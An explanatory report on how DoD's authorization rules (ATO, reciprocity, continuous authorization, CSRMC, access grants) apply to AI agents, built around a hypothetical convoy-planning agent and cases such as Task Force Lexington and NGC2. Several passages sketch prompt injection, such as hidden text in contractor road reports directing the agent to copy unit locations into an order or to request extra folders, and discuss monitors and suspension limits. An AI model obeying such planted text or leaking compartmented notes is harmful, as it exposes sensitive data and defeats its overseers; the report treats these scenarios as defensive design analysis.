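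Carahsoft resells software to the government, and its partner Second Front Systems runs a platform for getting products authorized, so both stand to gain from a broad reading. Under the dispute process in Carahsoft's own summary, a receiving official can still object to the first assessment but has to explain why. Carahsoft's statement that other officials should "automatically accept" that assessment is therefore too strong. An earlier House draft gave more weight to the people who would use the product. It would have required officials to consult current or planned mission owners before approving or denying a cloud service, according to Breaking Defense's *House subcommittee pushes for reciprocity guidance for cloud computing in draft NDAA* (2024).

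For an agent platform, the conditions carried over from the original approval could matter most. If an Air Force official approved a platform on the condition that its agents only save drafts, a Navy office that adopts the approval should inherit the same limit. The office could forget this condition when it relies on the approval.

Section 1522 also requires a directory of all DoD authorizing officials. Carroll wrote in August 2026, 20 months after the act became law, that no consolidated and accessible directory existed. DoD may have an internal list that program managers cannot access, but it would not help them find the right official.

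The September 2026 instruction is more direct than the 2024 playbook, which called for officials to give each system "careful consideration". Shared software platforms must now produce machine-readable evidence, such as lists of components, records of how the software was built and security scan results. Authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". The evidence must also identify remaining risks, so an official who accepts it should at least know what the first assessors left unfixed.

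These kinds of evidence suit conventional software, where the same code should behave much the same for the Army as for the Navy. They would show that both services had received the same agent platform and that nobody had tampered with it on the way, but not what a Navy clerk has told an agent to do. An official could accept all the evidence and still have good reason to test the agent on Navy tasks.

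### Intelligence data and the second approval

None of these measures requires the intelligence community to accept a DoD approval. FISMA makes each agency head responsible only for that agency's own systems, so an agent that handles sensitive compartmented information still needs the intelligence community's own ATO. The 2026 software instruction states that it does not change the intelligence community's authority over its systems, and the fiscal 2026 law on ATO delays does not cover intelligence community officials.

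The second approval has a practical purpose as well as a legal one. Suppose the movement agent reads an intercepted message about an ambush and drafts an order that sends the convoy down another road. The movement office wants exactly that order, but if the convoy turns away an hour after the enemy discussed the ambush, the enemy may work out that somebody was listening. The agent would have exposed the source without copying any of the message. An official who thinks mainly about convoys might accept that risk more readily than the agency that spent years getting access to the enemy's radio traffic.

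An agent's memory adds to the problem because the agent can save a note about the ambush and later use it in a draft for an unclassified audience. The information would then have left the compartment even though every login worked. An intelligence official would want to know where the agent's notes go and who can read the drafts that use them.

The movement office could avoid the second approval by keeping the agent away from raw intelligence. An intelligence officer would read the intercept and write the agent a short warning at a lower classification, such as "avoid the northern road until Thursday". Carroll's distinction between raw and finished intelligence supports this approach, because raw intelligence is what agencies typically place in compartments. Writing the warnings takes time, however, and a busy intelligence officer may become the bottleneck that the agent was supposed to remove.

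Carroll writes that the intelligence community can be the faster of the two to approve a system because it has a flatter structure, a single process and mandatory shared IT services. The delay comes from doing the work twice, for reviewers who want different controls and documents. An official with authority from both sides can reduce the number of meetings but must still follow both sets of rules. Carroll expects these cases to become more common as military AI systems combine intelligence with operational data.

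### Why officials repeat each other's work

Carroll writes that reciprocity fails inside DoD, where it is supposed to be normal, partly because officials ask for different controls and documents even when the missions are similar. In her hypothetical example, an Army official receives an Air Force package for a drone swarm, struggles with the format, prefers another way of assessing the risk and declines to approve it. The program manager could appeal but builds a new package because the unit needs the drones.

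A common format would remove some of this friction, and she recommends NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which presents security documents as structured data that software can read. Such a format would not remove differences that exist for good reasons. A ship can lose its connection for days, so the Navy official is right to ask for a control that the Army official ignored, one that covers what an agent does when it cannot reach the login service. An office in the Pentagon may never face that problem.

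Earlier approvals are also hard to find and interpret. Programs cannot search across the repositories, and the original official has to approve access to each package by hand. The receiving staff must then work out who operates each shared control and whether the old findings fit their own tolerance for risk. The strongest argument for the restrictions is that each package lists a system's unrepaired weaknesses, so an attacker could gain a great deal by stealing one account with access to every package. DoD could keep the findings locked but publish an internal index of each system's name, official and approval level, so that programs could at least see which packages they could request.

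Carroll's remaining reason is that officials have no strong incentive to reuse a colleague's assessment. Repeating a review mostly takes up other people's time, while an official who relies on a bad assessment is responsible for the consequences. Their caution may be useful, since a second reviewer will sometimes catch what the first one missed. Carroll gives no figures on how often this happens, so it is hard to say whether repeated reviews are mainly a waste or a time-consuming safeguard that occasionally works.

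### Approval by default

Carroll proposes reversing the default, so that DoD and the intelligence community extend the "presumption of adequacy" to defined classes of system that meet a published set of critical controls. An ATO from any of their authorizing officials would then allow every service to field the system immediately. Systems would undergo continuous AI red teaming after deployment to find weaknesses, and a "no list" would exclude cases such as nuclear command and control, nuclear submarines and piloted next-generation fighters. Officials would have to justify adding a system to that list.

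She rejects a bolder suggestion from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, to drop the compliance requirements that precede approval and make vendors pay if something went wrong. She objects that money cannot undo the loss of sensitive data or lives. Her own plan keeps one full approval at the start.

Everything then depends on that one approval, which is worrying because Carroll reports in her brief that programs already go "authorizing official shopping" for somebody who has time for them. She adds that the lack of a directory encourages them to look for officials who seem to ask for less paperwork or apply less stringent risk assessments. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system and judges it independently, without knowing about earlier refusals. A program that can keep asking up to ten officials then has about a 40% chance of getting a wrongful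 approval. Today that mistake would probably stay within one service for a while. Under Carroll's plan, it could spread to all the services at once, and the AI red teams might miss it in every one.

Publishing the critical controls would make lenient officials less lenient, and DoD could also require programs to disclose every earlier refusal. With both safeguards, the proposal looks reasonable for ordinary office software. It is riskier for agents, because the class "staff assistant" could include one agent that summarizes meeting minutes and another that orders trucks. Default approval would be much safer for a class defined by effects, such as "reads unclassified files and saves drafts", than for one defined by product.

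### AI reciprocity agents

Carroll also wants DoD to experiment with AI agents that do the reciprocity work. Security staff now request access to separate databases, including FedRAMP's, the military's eMASS and the intelligence community's Xacta, and import the results by hand. An agent would monitor these databases and pull new assessment reports as they appeared. If a report revealed a vulnerability in a cloud service, the agent would pass it to the AI red team of each system that used the service. Each red team would then check whether the flaw threatened its system or whether other safeguards already blocked it.

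The movement office's package might contain a copy of last year's cloud assessment, and nobody in the office has time to look for a newer one. With such an agent, the office could learn about a flaw soon after the assessors reported it.

The main objection, which Carroll raises herself, is that the agent would gather vulnerability data from across the government in one place. If 500 systems each have ten known weaknesses, an attacker who breaks into one system's package learns of ten, while an attacker who controls the agent could learn of all 5,000. The attacker might not have to break in, because a misleading instruction in one assessment report could influence an agent that reads all the others.

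Carroll proposes a joint task force of military, intelligence and civilian experts to govern the agents. It could hide the names of systems and units, have people check exports, and regularly attack the agents to see whether they leak information. She would start with low-impact, unclassified systems, expand only if the benefits outweighed the risks, and permanently exclude nuclear command and control. Hiding names would help less than it seems, because an unusual combination of software may identify a system as clearly as its name does.

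A more limited design might deliver much of the benefit. Each cloud service could send its new assessment reports to subscribing systems, and a local tool at each system could compare the reports with that system's list of components. No agent would need to read every repository, and the movement office's weaknesses would stay in its own package. The design would be worse at finding patterns across the department, such as the same faulty setting in 40 systems, and offices without a subscription would not receive the reports.

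## Approval that continues while the system changes

The movement office would learn from an up-to-date assessment report that something its agent runs on had changed. The office would then have to find out whether its own approval still covered the changed system. An ATO with an expiry date works if the system stays much the same until that date, so that the official can review the few important changes one at a time.

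That is a reasonable assumption for the software in an old radar. If its developers release four updates a year, the official reviews 12 during a three-year approval, which takes 24 weeks at two weeks per review. A team that releases an update every working day would produce about 750 in the same period, and reviewing them one after another would take almost 29 years. The team would have to release its changes in large batches instead. Known weaknesses would stay open while their fixes waited, and a new fault would be hard to trace because it arrived with hundreds of other changes.

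DoD uses continuous authorization (cATO) to keep an approval in force while a system changes. The authorizing official relies on ongoing monitoring and a trusted development process instead of reviewing every update afresh.

### From Kessel Run to the 2024 criteria

The Air Force tried this kind of approval in 2018 with Kessel Run, a unit that writes software for planning air operations. After officials examined how the unit built and tested its software, the unit could deploy updates without a separate authorization for each. DoD set department-wide requirements in a February 2022 memo and in 2024 published criteria for judging whether a team meets them.

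Continuing approval has three requirements. Continuous monitoring means the team and the official can see at any time whether the controls are working, mostly from automated data. Active cyber defense means somebody can detect an attack and respond while it is happening. Secure software development means the team uses an approved form of DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations. In practice, each change passes through a pipeline, a chain of tools that tests the new code, scans it for weaknesses, packages it and releases it.

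Continuous authorization (cATO) speeds up releases after a system's first approval. The system still needs that initial ATO, and the team must also show that its pipeline and monitoring can be trusted. A staff office with a new agent therefore gains nothing from cATO on the first day unless it builds on a platform that already has a cATO.

Newcomers lose most of their time getting the first approval, according to Carroll, who writes that reformers have left the first half of the process almost untouched. She cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months and more than half of the projects lost time getting accounts or portal access. One firm's projects may not be typical. Carroll looked for baseline figures on approval times in public sources and inside government but found none, so nobody can tell from published data how much time cATO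 has saved.

Bryon Kroger, who helped found Kessel Run and now leads Rise8, believes that DoD has misunderstood cATO. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, Kroger (2026) complains that officials treat it as a certificate and expect new teams to meet the standards of teams with years of practice. He argues that if a system in use has 100 vulnerabilities and a new build has 90, blocking the build because it is "not secure enough" leaves everyone worse off.

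His company works on government software and would benefit from faster releases, but the argument is sound when the new build differs only in having fewer weaknesses. It is weaker for an agent, because an update could remove ten software vulnerabilities and also make the agent more willing to act on a doubtful report. A count of vulnerabilities would not show the second effect.

### The construct DoD announced in 2025

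On 24 September 2025, DoD announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), a broader scheme that includes continuous authorization. In the Department of War's announcement, officials criticized the old framework for its static checklists and manual work, and promised "dynamic, automated, and continuous risk management". The CSRMC has five phases, which the Department of Defense chart pairs with the steps of the RMF.

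| Phase | What happens | RMF steps |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team builds security into the architecture | Prepare, Categorize, Select |
| Build | The team carries out the design and reaches initial operating capability | Implement |
| Test | Testers validate and stress the system before full operating capability | Assess |
| Onboard | Automated monitoring starts at deployment | Authorize |
| Operations | Staff use live dashboards and alerts to find and answer threats | Monitor |

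A system reaches initial operating capability two phases before anyone authorizes it, even though the 2022 instruction forbids operation without a valid authorization. This is probably because the system isn't yet in production. In the chart, work in the Build phase starts in "lower environments", which are copies for development and testing, and the system reaches its production environment only in the Onboard phase.

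During the Onboard phase, the risk, critical controls and required documents are reviewed by a cybersecurity service provider, an organization that monitors and defends systems for their owners. The provider can accept the system fully, or partially with isolation, new sensors and further review. Once the provider accepts it for continuous monitoring, a cATO becomes possible. If a high risk appears later, the provider's watch officer decides whether to disconnect the system.

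The scheme also has ten tenets. Automation, DevSecOps, and continuous monitoring and ATO relate most closely to continuous authorization. Enterprise services and inheritance covers borrowed controls, and reciprocity covers reused assessments. DoD also wants teams to identify critical controls and base assessments on real threats. Cyber survivability means a system can keep working under attack, and operationalization means the people concerned can see the system's risk in near real time. The remaining tenet is training.

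Few of these ideas were new in 2025, and their value depends on details that DoD has mostly not made public. With a list of critical controls, a program would know what it must get right, but Carroll was still asking for one in August 2026. Kroger thinks the RMF was slow because people misused it, not because of its design, and that the new scheme will work only if people do the same steps properly. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, similarly said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process".

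### Whether Instruction 8510.01 is still in force

Neither the chart nor the list of tenets that DoD published with the announcement cancels Instruction 8510.01, although the announcement refers to "the previous Risk Management Framework", as if the old rules had lapsed. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, also reports on a memo covering the phases and the ten tenets, and calls the memo an initial policy.

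CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), dated 4 November, still listed Instruction 8510.01 six weeks after the announcement. The chart is imperfect evidence because its editors miss some errors, such as giving the instruction the title of its 2014 edition. But the chart's changelog includes changes as small as repaired links, so a cancellation would probably have appeared there. Its entries through April 2026 record neither a cancellation nor a formal issuance for the construct. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* still promises training for "RMF practitioners".

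The Department of War's September 2026 software instruction, 8430.01, does not settle the matter, though it would have been a natural place to do so. It mentions neither the RMF nor the CSRMC and does not list 8510.01 among its references. It refers only to "risk management processes" and sends readers to a Cybersecurity Knowledge Service, apparently the new name of the RMF Knowledge Service. The department may have wanted wording that would still apply if the framework changed.

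Most plausibly, Instruction 8510.01 remains in force and the construct reorganizes the work done under it, though there could be a restricted memo to the contrary. Until DoD publishes a replacement, an office that skips an RMF step because of a press release has little to support that decision if someone objects.

The authorizing official still signs an ATO. The new instruction requires officials to "issue and maintain" one for software that a vendor runs as an online service, and the construct's chart keeps the Authorize step. The instruction also directs components to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, but DoD does not let authorizing officials delegate the decision to accept a system's risk. A development team can decide that an update is ready for release, but the official has to decide whether the team's process and monitoring are good enough for it to keep making such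 decisions.

### What the software instruction requires

Component heads must treat their pipelines as critical infrastructure, to be authorized, monitored and protected according to the importance of the mission, because an attacker who controls a pipeline can put the same change into everything it releases.

Software factories and services in DoD's shared catalog need protection for at least moderate confidentiality and integrity. Development teams must test the pipeline, code repositories, server setup scripts and running applications against attack. The requirement for machine-readable evidence applies to all software on DoD networks, not just shared platforms. DoD accepts that automated checks supply only part of the evidence, so it also requires teams to undergo periodic tests by independent government testers.

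The instruction has extra rules for AI that helps write software. Teams can use an AI service on DoD's own code only if the service has explicit cybersecurity approval and its developers followed the requirements in DoD's AI tailoring guide. The contract must bar the vendor from sharing government data or prompts or using them to train outside models, and designated authorities must be able to audit the service. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety, so a coding agent cannot approve its own changes to the code that limits its access.

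The most useful provision for agents in general is about reliability. For each "AI-enabled capability", a component must determine the risks of the particular use, define measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them during operation. The provision could cover a staff agent even though it is in a part of the instruction about software development, because its wording is broader and the instruction's procedures also cover platforms on which people build software with little or no code. If the provision applies to the movement agent, the office could track how often the officer has to correct a draft. The instruction does not state what must happen if the agent misses its benchmark.

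Its definition of software includes computer programs made up of instructions or statements that cause a computer to perform an operation, whatever medium they are recorded in. A clerk's paragraph telling an agent to draft orders from the latest vehicle report arguably fits. Read literally, the rule would require machine-readable evidence for every such paragraph, which DoD probably did not intend. But if the paragraph is not software, the most easily changed part of the agent falls outside the rules for changing software.

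### Which changes to an agent are significant?

NIST's 2018 guidance defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. Its examples include a new or upgraded application and a change in the types of information the system handles. A significant change may require the official to revisit the authorization, though the review can focus on the affected parts. DoD's guidance is on the restricted Knowledge Service, so the answers in the following table are inferences from NIST's definition.

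| Change | Would a software pipeline check it? | When it is probably significant |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Only if the platform owner tests it there | Whenever the agent can act without a person's approval |
| Edited instructions | Usually not | If the edit changes the task, the sources the agent trusts or when it asks a person |
| Added tool | The tool's code, but not the choice to give it to this agent | If the tool can send or change something |
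| Wider data connection | The connecting code, but not the data | If the data is more sensitive or outsiders can write to it |
| Accumulated memory | No | If saved notes change later actions |

A new model version can change how an agent handles every task, even though it resembles an application upgrade. The platform owner may also offer it to every agent at once. Running 300 test tasks for each of the first 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil would take about 31 million runs. A sensible owner would test a sample of the ordinary drafting agents and individually test only the agents that can act on outside systems. Those agents could keep the old version until they passed, if the vendor still supplied it.

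The length of an edit to the instructions is a poor guide to its importance. A clerk might change "use reports less than a day old" to "use the latest report available" because the agent keeps stopping when a report is late. That small change allows the agent to send trucks based on a week-old report. Another clerk might rewrite three pages to improve the layout of the orders without changing any destination.

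A new tool is easier to judge. If an agent that could only save drafts can now send them, the official accepted the risk of a different system. The low risk rating depended on the officer's check, which the send tool makes it possible to skip. A tool that converts miles to kilometers would not need the official's attention, although a bad conversion could still cause a wrong order.

Adding a data connection can add risk even if the agent only reads. With access to the personnel database, the agent could put personal information into its drafts. If it could read a mailbox that receives outside email, strangers could send text to the model, including text written to mislead it. The official would have accepted the original risk because only the command's own staff wrote the reports.

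Memory is the hardest case because it changes the agent without anyone deciding to. If the agent saves ten notes a working day, it has about 600 after three months. One might record that a certain depot always has spare trucks, which was true the week the agent wrote it but may no longer be true. Because the agent changes gradually, a rule triggered by a significant change may never apply. The office could delete notes after 30 days or test the agent every month with its current memory. It could also turn memory off, but the agent would then forget useful facts such as a bridge closure.

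Several minor changes can also add up. An agent that began by drafting orders in January might by summer have a new model, rewritten instructions, two more tools and a full memory, though the people who made each change may reasonably have considered it minor. Reviewers should therefore compare the agent with the version the official approved, not with the previous version.

### Does trust in a pipeline extend to an agent?

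The case for approving a pipeline is strong for ordinary software. An assessor checks who can submit code, which tests it must pass and whether anyone can bypass them. Every release goes through the same checks, and a digital signature shows that nobody altered it afterward. If the checks are good, the official has about as much reason to trust the 200th release as the first, and may have more, because daily use exposes faults in the process and a small release is easy to reverse.

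This reasoning depends on the important changes passing through the pipeline, and for an agent, many do not. The clerk's edit, the saved notes and the mailbox full of strangers' messages can all change what the agent does without changing its code. Monitoring that looks only for new code would miss these changes.

Ordinary programs also depend on data and settings. A payroll program will pay the wrong amount if a clerk enters the wrong salary, and nobody reauthorizes the program for each entry. But a programmer decided in advance how a salary figure could affect the result, and no figure will make the program email the personnel file to another command. Text in a report could lead an agent to attempt something comparable if the agent has the tools.

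It would be better to put more of the agent through the pipeline. The platform could save every version of the agent's instructions, as it would for code, keep the model version fixed, and run test tasks before an edit takes effect. This seems worthwhile for an agent that drafts orders for a whole command, but it would be excessive for one that summarizes a single clerk's files, since part of the appeal of Agent Designer is that the clerk can change an agent in a minute.

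Even an agent with a fixed model, fixed instructions and no memory will behave differently when its inputs change, as in a crisis. An official can reasonably trust an approved pipeline for the software around the model, the tools and the limits on what those tools can do, but has to watch what the agent does before trusting its choices.

### What monitoring would require

Kroger writes that scans are the easy part of continuous monitoring, and this is especially true for agents. A scan can show that the movement agent's server has its latest patches while the agent sends fuel to the wrong depot. Monitoring the agent's behavior would require action logs, limits that automatically suspend it when it exceeds them, repeated tests and a person with authority to stop it.

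Each log entry should identify the versions of the agent's model, instructions and memory in use at the time. Otherwise, the office could see that the agent sent a wrong order but might be unable to reproduce the mistake if somebody had since edited the instructions.

Automatic limits matter because people respond more slowly than an agent acts. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a July 2026 memo that gives service providers at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to Cyber Command. An agent that makes 20,000 record changes a day could make 60,000 in 72 hours. If the platform suspends it after 200 changes in an hour, a sudden fault does much less damage and the provider has time to investigate. The office could also set limits on destinations, the number of vehicles in an order, and the share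 of drafts the officer has to correct.

A suspended agent does not have to stop completely. Thomas wants systems that react to an anomaly and "lower the temperature" until a person steps in. The movement agent, for example, could keep saving drafts but no longer be able to send them. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because a model that misreads its task may also misread an instruction to stop.

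Repeat tests are meant to catch gradual changes that trigger no limit. Suppose the agent used to fail one test task in 1,000 and a change has raised this to one in 100. If the office runs 300 independent tasks every week and suspends the agent after a single failure, it has about a 95% chance of catching the worse version in the first week. But it would also suspend the good version about one week in four. If it waits for two failures in the same week, it has about an 80% chance of catching the worse version in the first week and wrongly suspends the good one only about twice a year. The better rule depends on how much harm a wrong order does and whether the staff can manage without the agent for a day.

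The person with authority to stop the agent must be able to see the problem. The service provider's watch officer may notice an unusual connection, but an order that sends 12 trucks to the wrong town looks like normal network traffic. Someone on duty in the movement office is more likely to spot it. Both should be able to suspend the agent without first finding the authorizing official, who can later set the terms for its return. They will hesitate to do so if nobody can do the work by hand. If the agent drafts 1,000 orders a day and the staff can write only 100, the office needs a rule for choosing which 100 to write, and the staff need some practice writing them.

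### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command is trying a gradual approach with real agents. In April 2026, it started Task Force Lexington to develop agents for a few cyber roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. According to MeriTalk, it has since expanded the effort to map out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including roles in network analysis and analytic support.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, said his staff decide task by task whether an agent can work alone or a person should check its work. The agents' teams check in with human teams daily, people review the work, and the staff retrain agents where necessary. The command intends to give agents more autonomy as they show what they can do. On 12 October 2026, Eubank said "all work right now" still had a human in the loop.

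That phrase can describe different safeguards. A person might approve every action before the agent takes it, or read a list of completed actions the next morning. If an agent mistakenly disconnects a server at 2 a.m., a morning review can only limit how long the outage lasts, whereas prior approval could have prevented it. Eubank's remarks about daily checks could refer to either safeguard.

Expanding autonomy one task at a time fits well with the idea of a significant change. An agent could earn permission to sort alerts without earning permission to block an account, and the command could take back one permission without withdrawing the whole agent. But each step removes a human check, which can change the risk even if the agent's code, model and tools stay the same. The authorizing official should therefore approve each step or set conditions in advance under which the command can take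 it. Eubank said these decisions happen "daily and weekly inside headquarters" but did not describe the authorizing official's part in them.

Retraining also limits how much evidence the command can collect about any one version of an agent. If an agent performs 100 checked actions of one kind a day and staff retrain it every week, each version completes at most 700. Even if all 700 were correct and independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 230. The command could combine several weeks of results if it had good reason to think that retraining changed the agent little, though such retraining was presumably not meant to fix much. Otherwise, the command would have to pause retraining long enough to collect more results before letting the agent act unchecked.

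The Army may soon face a harder version of this choice with Project Griffin. The project's central decision-making component is called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. More than 100 companies applied, and Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, expected to announce awards to two of them on 16 October for the part that takes action. An agent that must contain an intruder within seconds cannot wait for a person to approve each move, so the official would have to judge the limits the operator sets in advance: which machines the agent can disconnect, how many at once, and who can reconnect them.

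## How much access an agent is given, and who grants it

An operator who limits which machines an agent can disconnect relies on other software to block every request outside that limit. Whether the software blocks a request depends on access grants, the permissions that let a person or program read particular data or use particular functions. An ATO does not supply these grants, so the movement office's agent could have a valid ATO and still be unable to open any vehicle reports.

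### Permission to run, connect and read

Before an agent can work with shared data, its office needs three permissions, which usually come from different people.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it settles for the movement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | The authorizing official for the agent or its platform | Whether the risk of running it is acceptable |
| Approval to connect | The officials responsible for the network or the system at the other end | Whether it can exchange data with the maintenance database |
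| Access to particular data | The information owner, often through rules that an administrator enters | Whether it may read this month's vehicle records |

The Army's rules for small drones separate permission to operate from permission to connect. Executive Gov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS* describes a February 2026 memo from Leonel Garciga, the Army's CIO, on drones of 55 pounds or less. A drone needs both an ATO and an authority to connect to join the department's network. Models on a list of vetted drones receive a type authorization, but each still needs approval to connect. A drone that never connects to an Army network needs no formal authorization if it meets the other requirements.

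The officials who run a network can also reject software that another command has accepted. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls military IT security a patchwork, in which each network or system commander decides which risks to accept. Some commands allowed NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, while the Army blocked it. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official who made that decision, told the magazine that the block was part of a wider move beyond experiments with such models.

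A clerk who builds an agent on GenAI.mil probably needs no new approval to connect it to the network, because the platform is already connected. The clerk still needs permission to use the data.

Permission to access restricted data depends on need to know. A clearance limits how sensitive the material a person sees can be, while need to know means that the person's duties require that particular material. A convoy planner with a secret clearance may read secret reports on the roads the convoy will use, but not a secret plan for a submarine patrol.

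An ATO cannot establish anyone's need to know, because the authorizing official judges the system and not each reader. An assessor can confirm that a database enforces its access list without knowing whether the list has the right names. The right names also change whenever people change jobs, while an ATO may last three years.

An agent has no duties of its own, so it probably has no need to know apart from that of the person it is working for. If 40 colleagues share one agent, the files it may properly use could differ for each of them.

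### Whose access the agent uses

The simplest design lets the agent use its user's access. Nobody has to create an account for the agent, and it cannot show its user anything the user could not already open. The email-search tools that Marines have built seem to work this way. But the agent also gets access unrelated to its task, often including the power to edit files and send messages.

An administrator can instead give the agent its own identity and list of rights. The office can then disable the agent without locking out the planner, and the agent's rights can be much narrower than the planner's. But the list tends to grow, because each new job adds a folder and nobody has a pressing reason to remove one. A colleague might also use the agent to read files they could not open directly.

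A third design gives the agent rights for one task at a time. A separate service checks who is asking and what the task is, then issues a credential that opens only the necessary files and soon expires. This design exposes the least data, but somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs.

### Three folders out of 50

Suppose a planner has access to 50 folders and asks the agent to draft Thursday's convoy order. The task needs three of them, which hold vehicle reports, road conditions and fuel stocks. Suppose also that, in the design with fixed rights, an administrator has given the agent access to 12 folders, including those three, to cover its various jobs.

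| Design | Folders within reach | Folders the task does not need | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from the planner | 50 | 47 | As long as the planner's login, perhaps 8 hours |
| Own identity, fixed rights | 12 | 9 | Until someone changes it |
| Rights for this task | 3 | 0 | 30 minutes |

While searching for a road number, the agent might find a folder about a future operation and mistakenly copy the operation's date into an order that goes to contract drivers. If the agent has the planner's access, nothing prevents this. If it has fixed rights to 12 folders, the mistake can happen only if that folder is one of them, and if it has rights only to what the task needs, the mistake cannot happen. All three designs would still let the agent draft from last week's vehicle report instead of today's, because both reports are in a folder that the task needs.

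A malicious instruction is worse because its author can aim for the most valuable data. Suppose outside contractors write some of the road reports, and one contains hidden text telling the agent to find a list of unit locations and add it to the order. If the model follows the instruction, an agent with the planner's access can search 47 unrelated folders for the list. If the planner can edit 20 of those folders, so can the agent. An agent with fixed rights can search nine unrelated folders. An agent with rights for the task can reach none, but it could still disclose the fuel stocks or send the convoy down the wrong road.

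An agent that borrows its user's access is sometimes safer than one with fixed rights, even though it can reach more folders. If a colleague cleared for only five folders uses an agent with fixed rights to 12, the answer could contain information from seven folders the colleague isn't cleared to read. An agent that borrowed the colleague's access could open only the five. The service that issues rights for a task should therefore grant access only to what the task needs and the user may already read.

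How long a credential lasts also matters, because someone who steals a fixed credential can use it at any hour and perhaps months later, while a stolen 30-minute credential soon stops working. Notes in the agent's memory can outlast the credential, though, so the platform would have to delete them when the credential expires or check the next user's access before using them.

At 1,000 tasks a day, no person can choose the folders for each one, so the office needs a rule such as "a convoy order gets these three folders". Some tasks will need an extra folder. If one in ten does, and a planner spends 30 seconds on each request, approvals take 50 minutes a day. A busy planner may start approving requests without reading them. Instructions in the hidden text could then lead the agent to request a fourth folder and give a plausible reason.

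### What DoD's identity system can enforce

DoD's identity system makes such narrow grants difficult. In November 2026, DISA asked companies for a prototype to replace it. According to Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system*, DISA acknowledged that the present system relies heavily on broad roles. If the role is "planner", for example, every planner might get the same 50 folders. DISA wants access decisions to also use attributes, which could include a person's unit, clearance, training and current duties.

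The system also does not automatically check whether a user's rights in different applications conflict. One officer's account might allow the officer to request fuel in one program and approve the request in another. The officer would probably know not to do both, but an agent using that account might do them as two steps of the same job. Granting narrower access for each task would help only if the service issuing the grant could check rights in both applications.

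*DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA called the new identity system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust architecture, which checks each request instead of trusting everyone already inside the network. The prototype should generally take no more than nine months, but the record so far is discouraging. Biometric Update reports that a production agreement for the existing system had an estimated value of $162 million, and that DISA did not pay for independent operational testing in fiscal 2025. In the meantime, individual platforms can set narrower limits through their own access controls.

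### The Army's September 2025 memo

Access was the central problem in an authorizing official's review of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new system for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the defense company Anduril won a $99.6 million agreement in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The prototype was supposed to combine data from many sources, on both secure and unclassified networks, for the 4th Infantry Division.

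Chiulli, who had blocked NIPRGPT, was the authorizing official for the prototype. On 5 September, he signed a memo about its security that soon reached the press. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. He added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

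The memo reported that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or operational need. It also reported that no log tracked what users did, so the Army could not have found out afterward whether someone had misused classified information.

The platform also hosted third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment. Those three are not necessarily riskier than the first, because a scan can flag weaknesses that turn out to be minor or impossible to exploit.

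Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", the level at which DoD's rules require the component's CIO to review a case. He based the rating on the likelihood that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access" through the platform and its third-party applications. He also wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The published excerpts include his risk rating but no decision on authorization.

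Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and told Reuters that the team had addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may be true, but it does not address the findings about other companies' applications or about who had access to what.

Garciga, the CIO and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings either. He said the Army's streamlined process had helped the program office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). The word "Resolves" in the article's title goes further than his statement, because a mitigation may reduce a weakness without removing it. His account is plausible, since such a review is meant to find problems in a prototype, but the Army did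 not publish a new assessment that would let outsiders check it.

### NGC2 by August 2026

The program grew quickly after the memo. In May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 across the whole division against cyber and electronic attacks. On 22 June, the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for the program, with Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

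About 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that some equipment overheated and connections failed fairly often, but the Army decided to start supplying core parts of the system to I Corps. In August, the Government Accountability Office recommended a detailed schedule and a long-term cost estimate, according to Edwards's *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (2026).

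The public evidence of repairs is strongest for the third-party applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications by August and that, according to an Army official, each went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering operational use. During testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. In October, the Army announced Project Gatekeeper, which will use AI to vet vendors' code in an isolated environment (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*).

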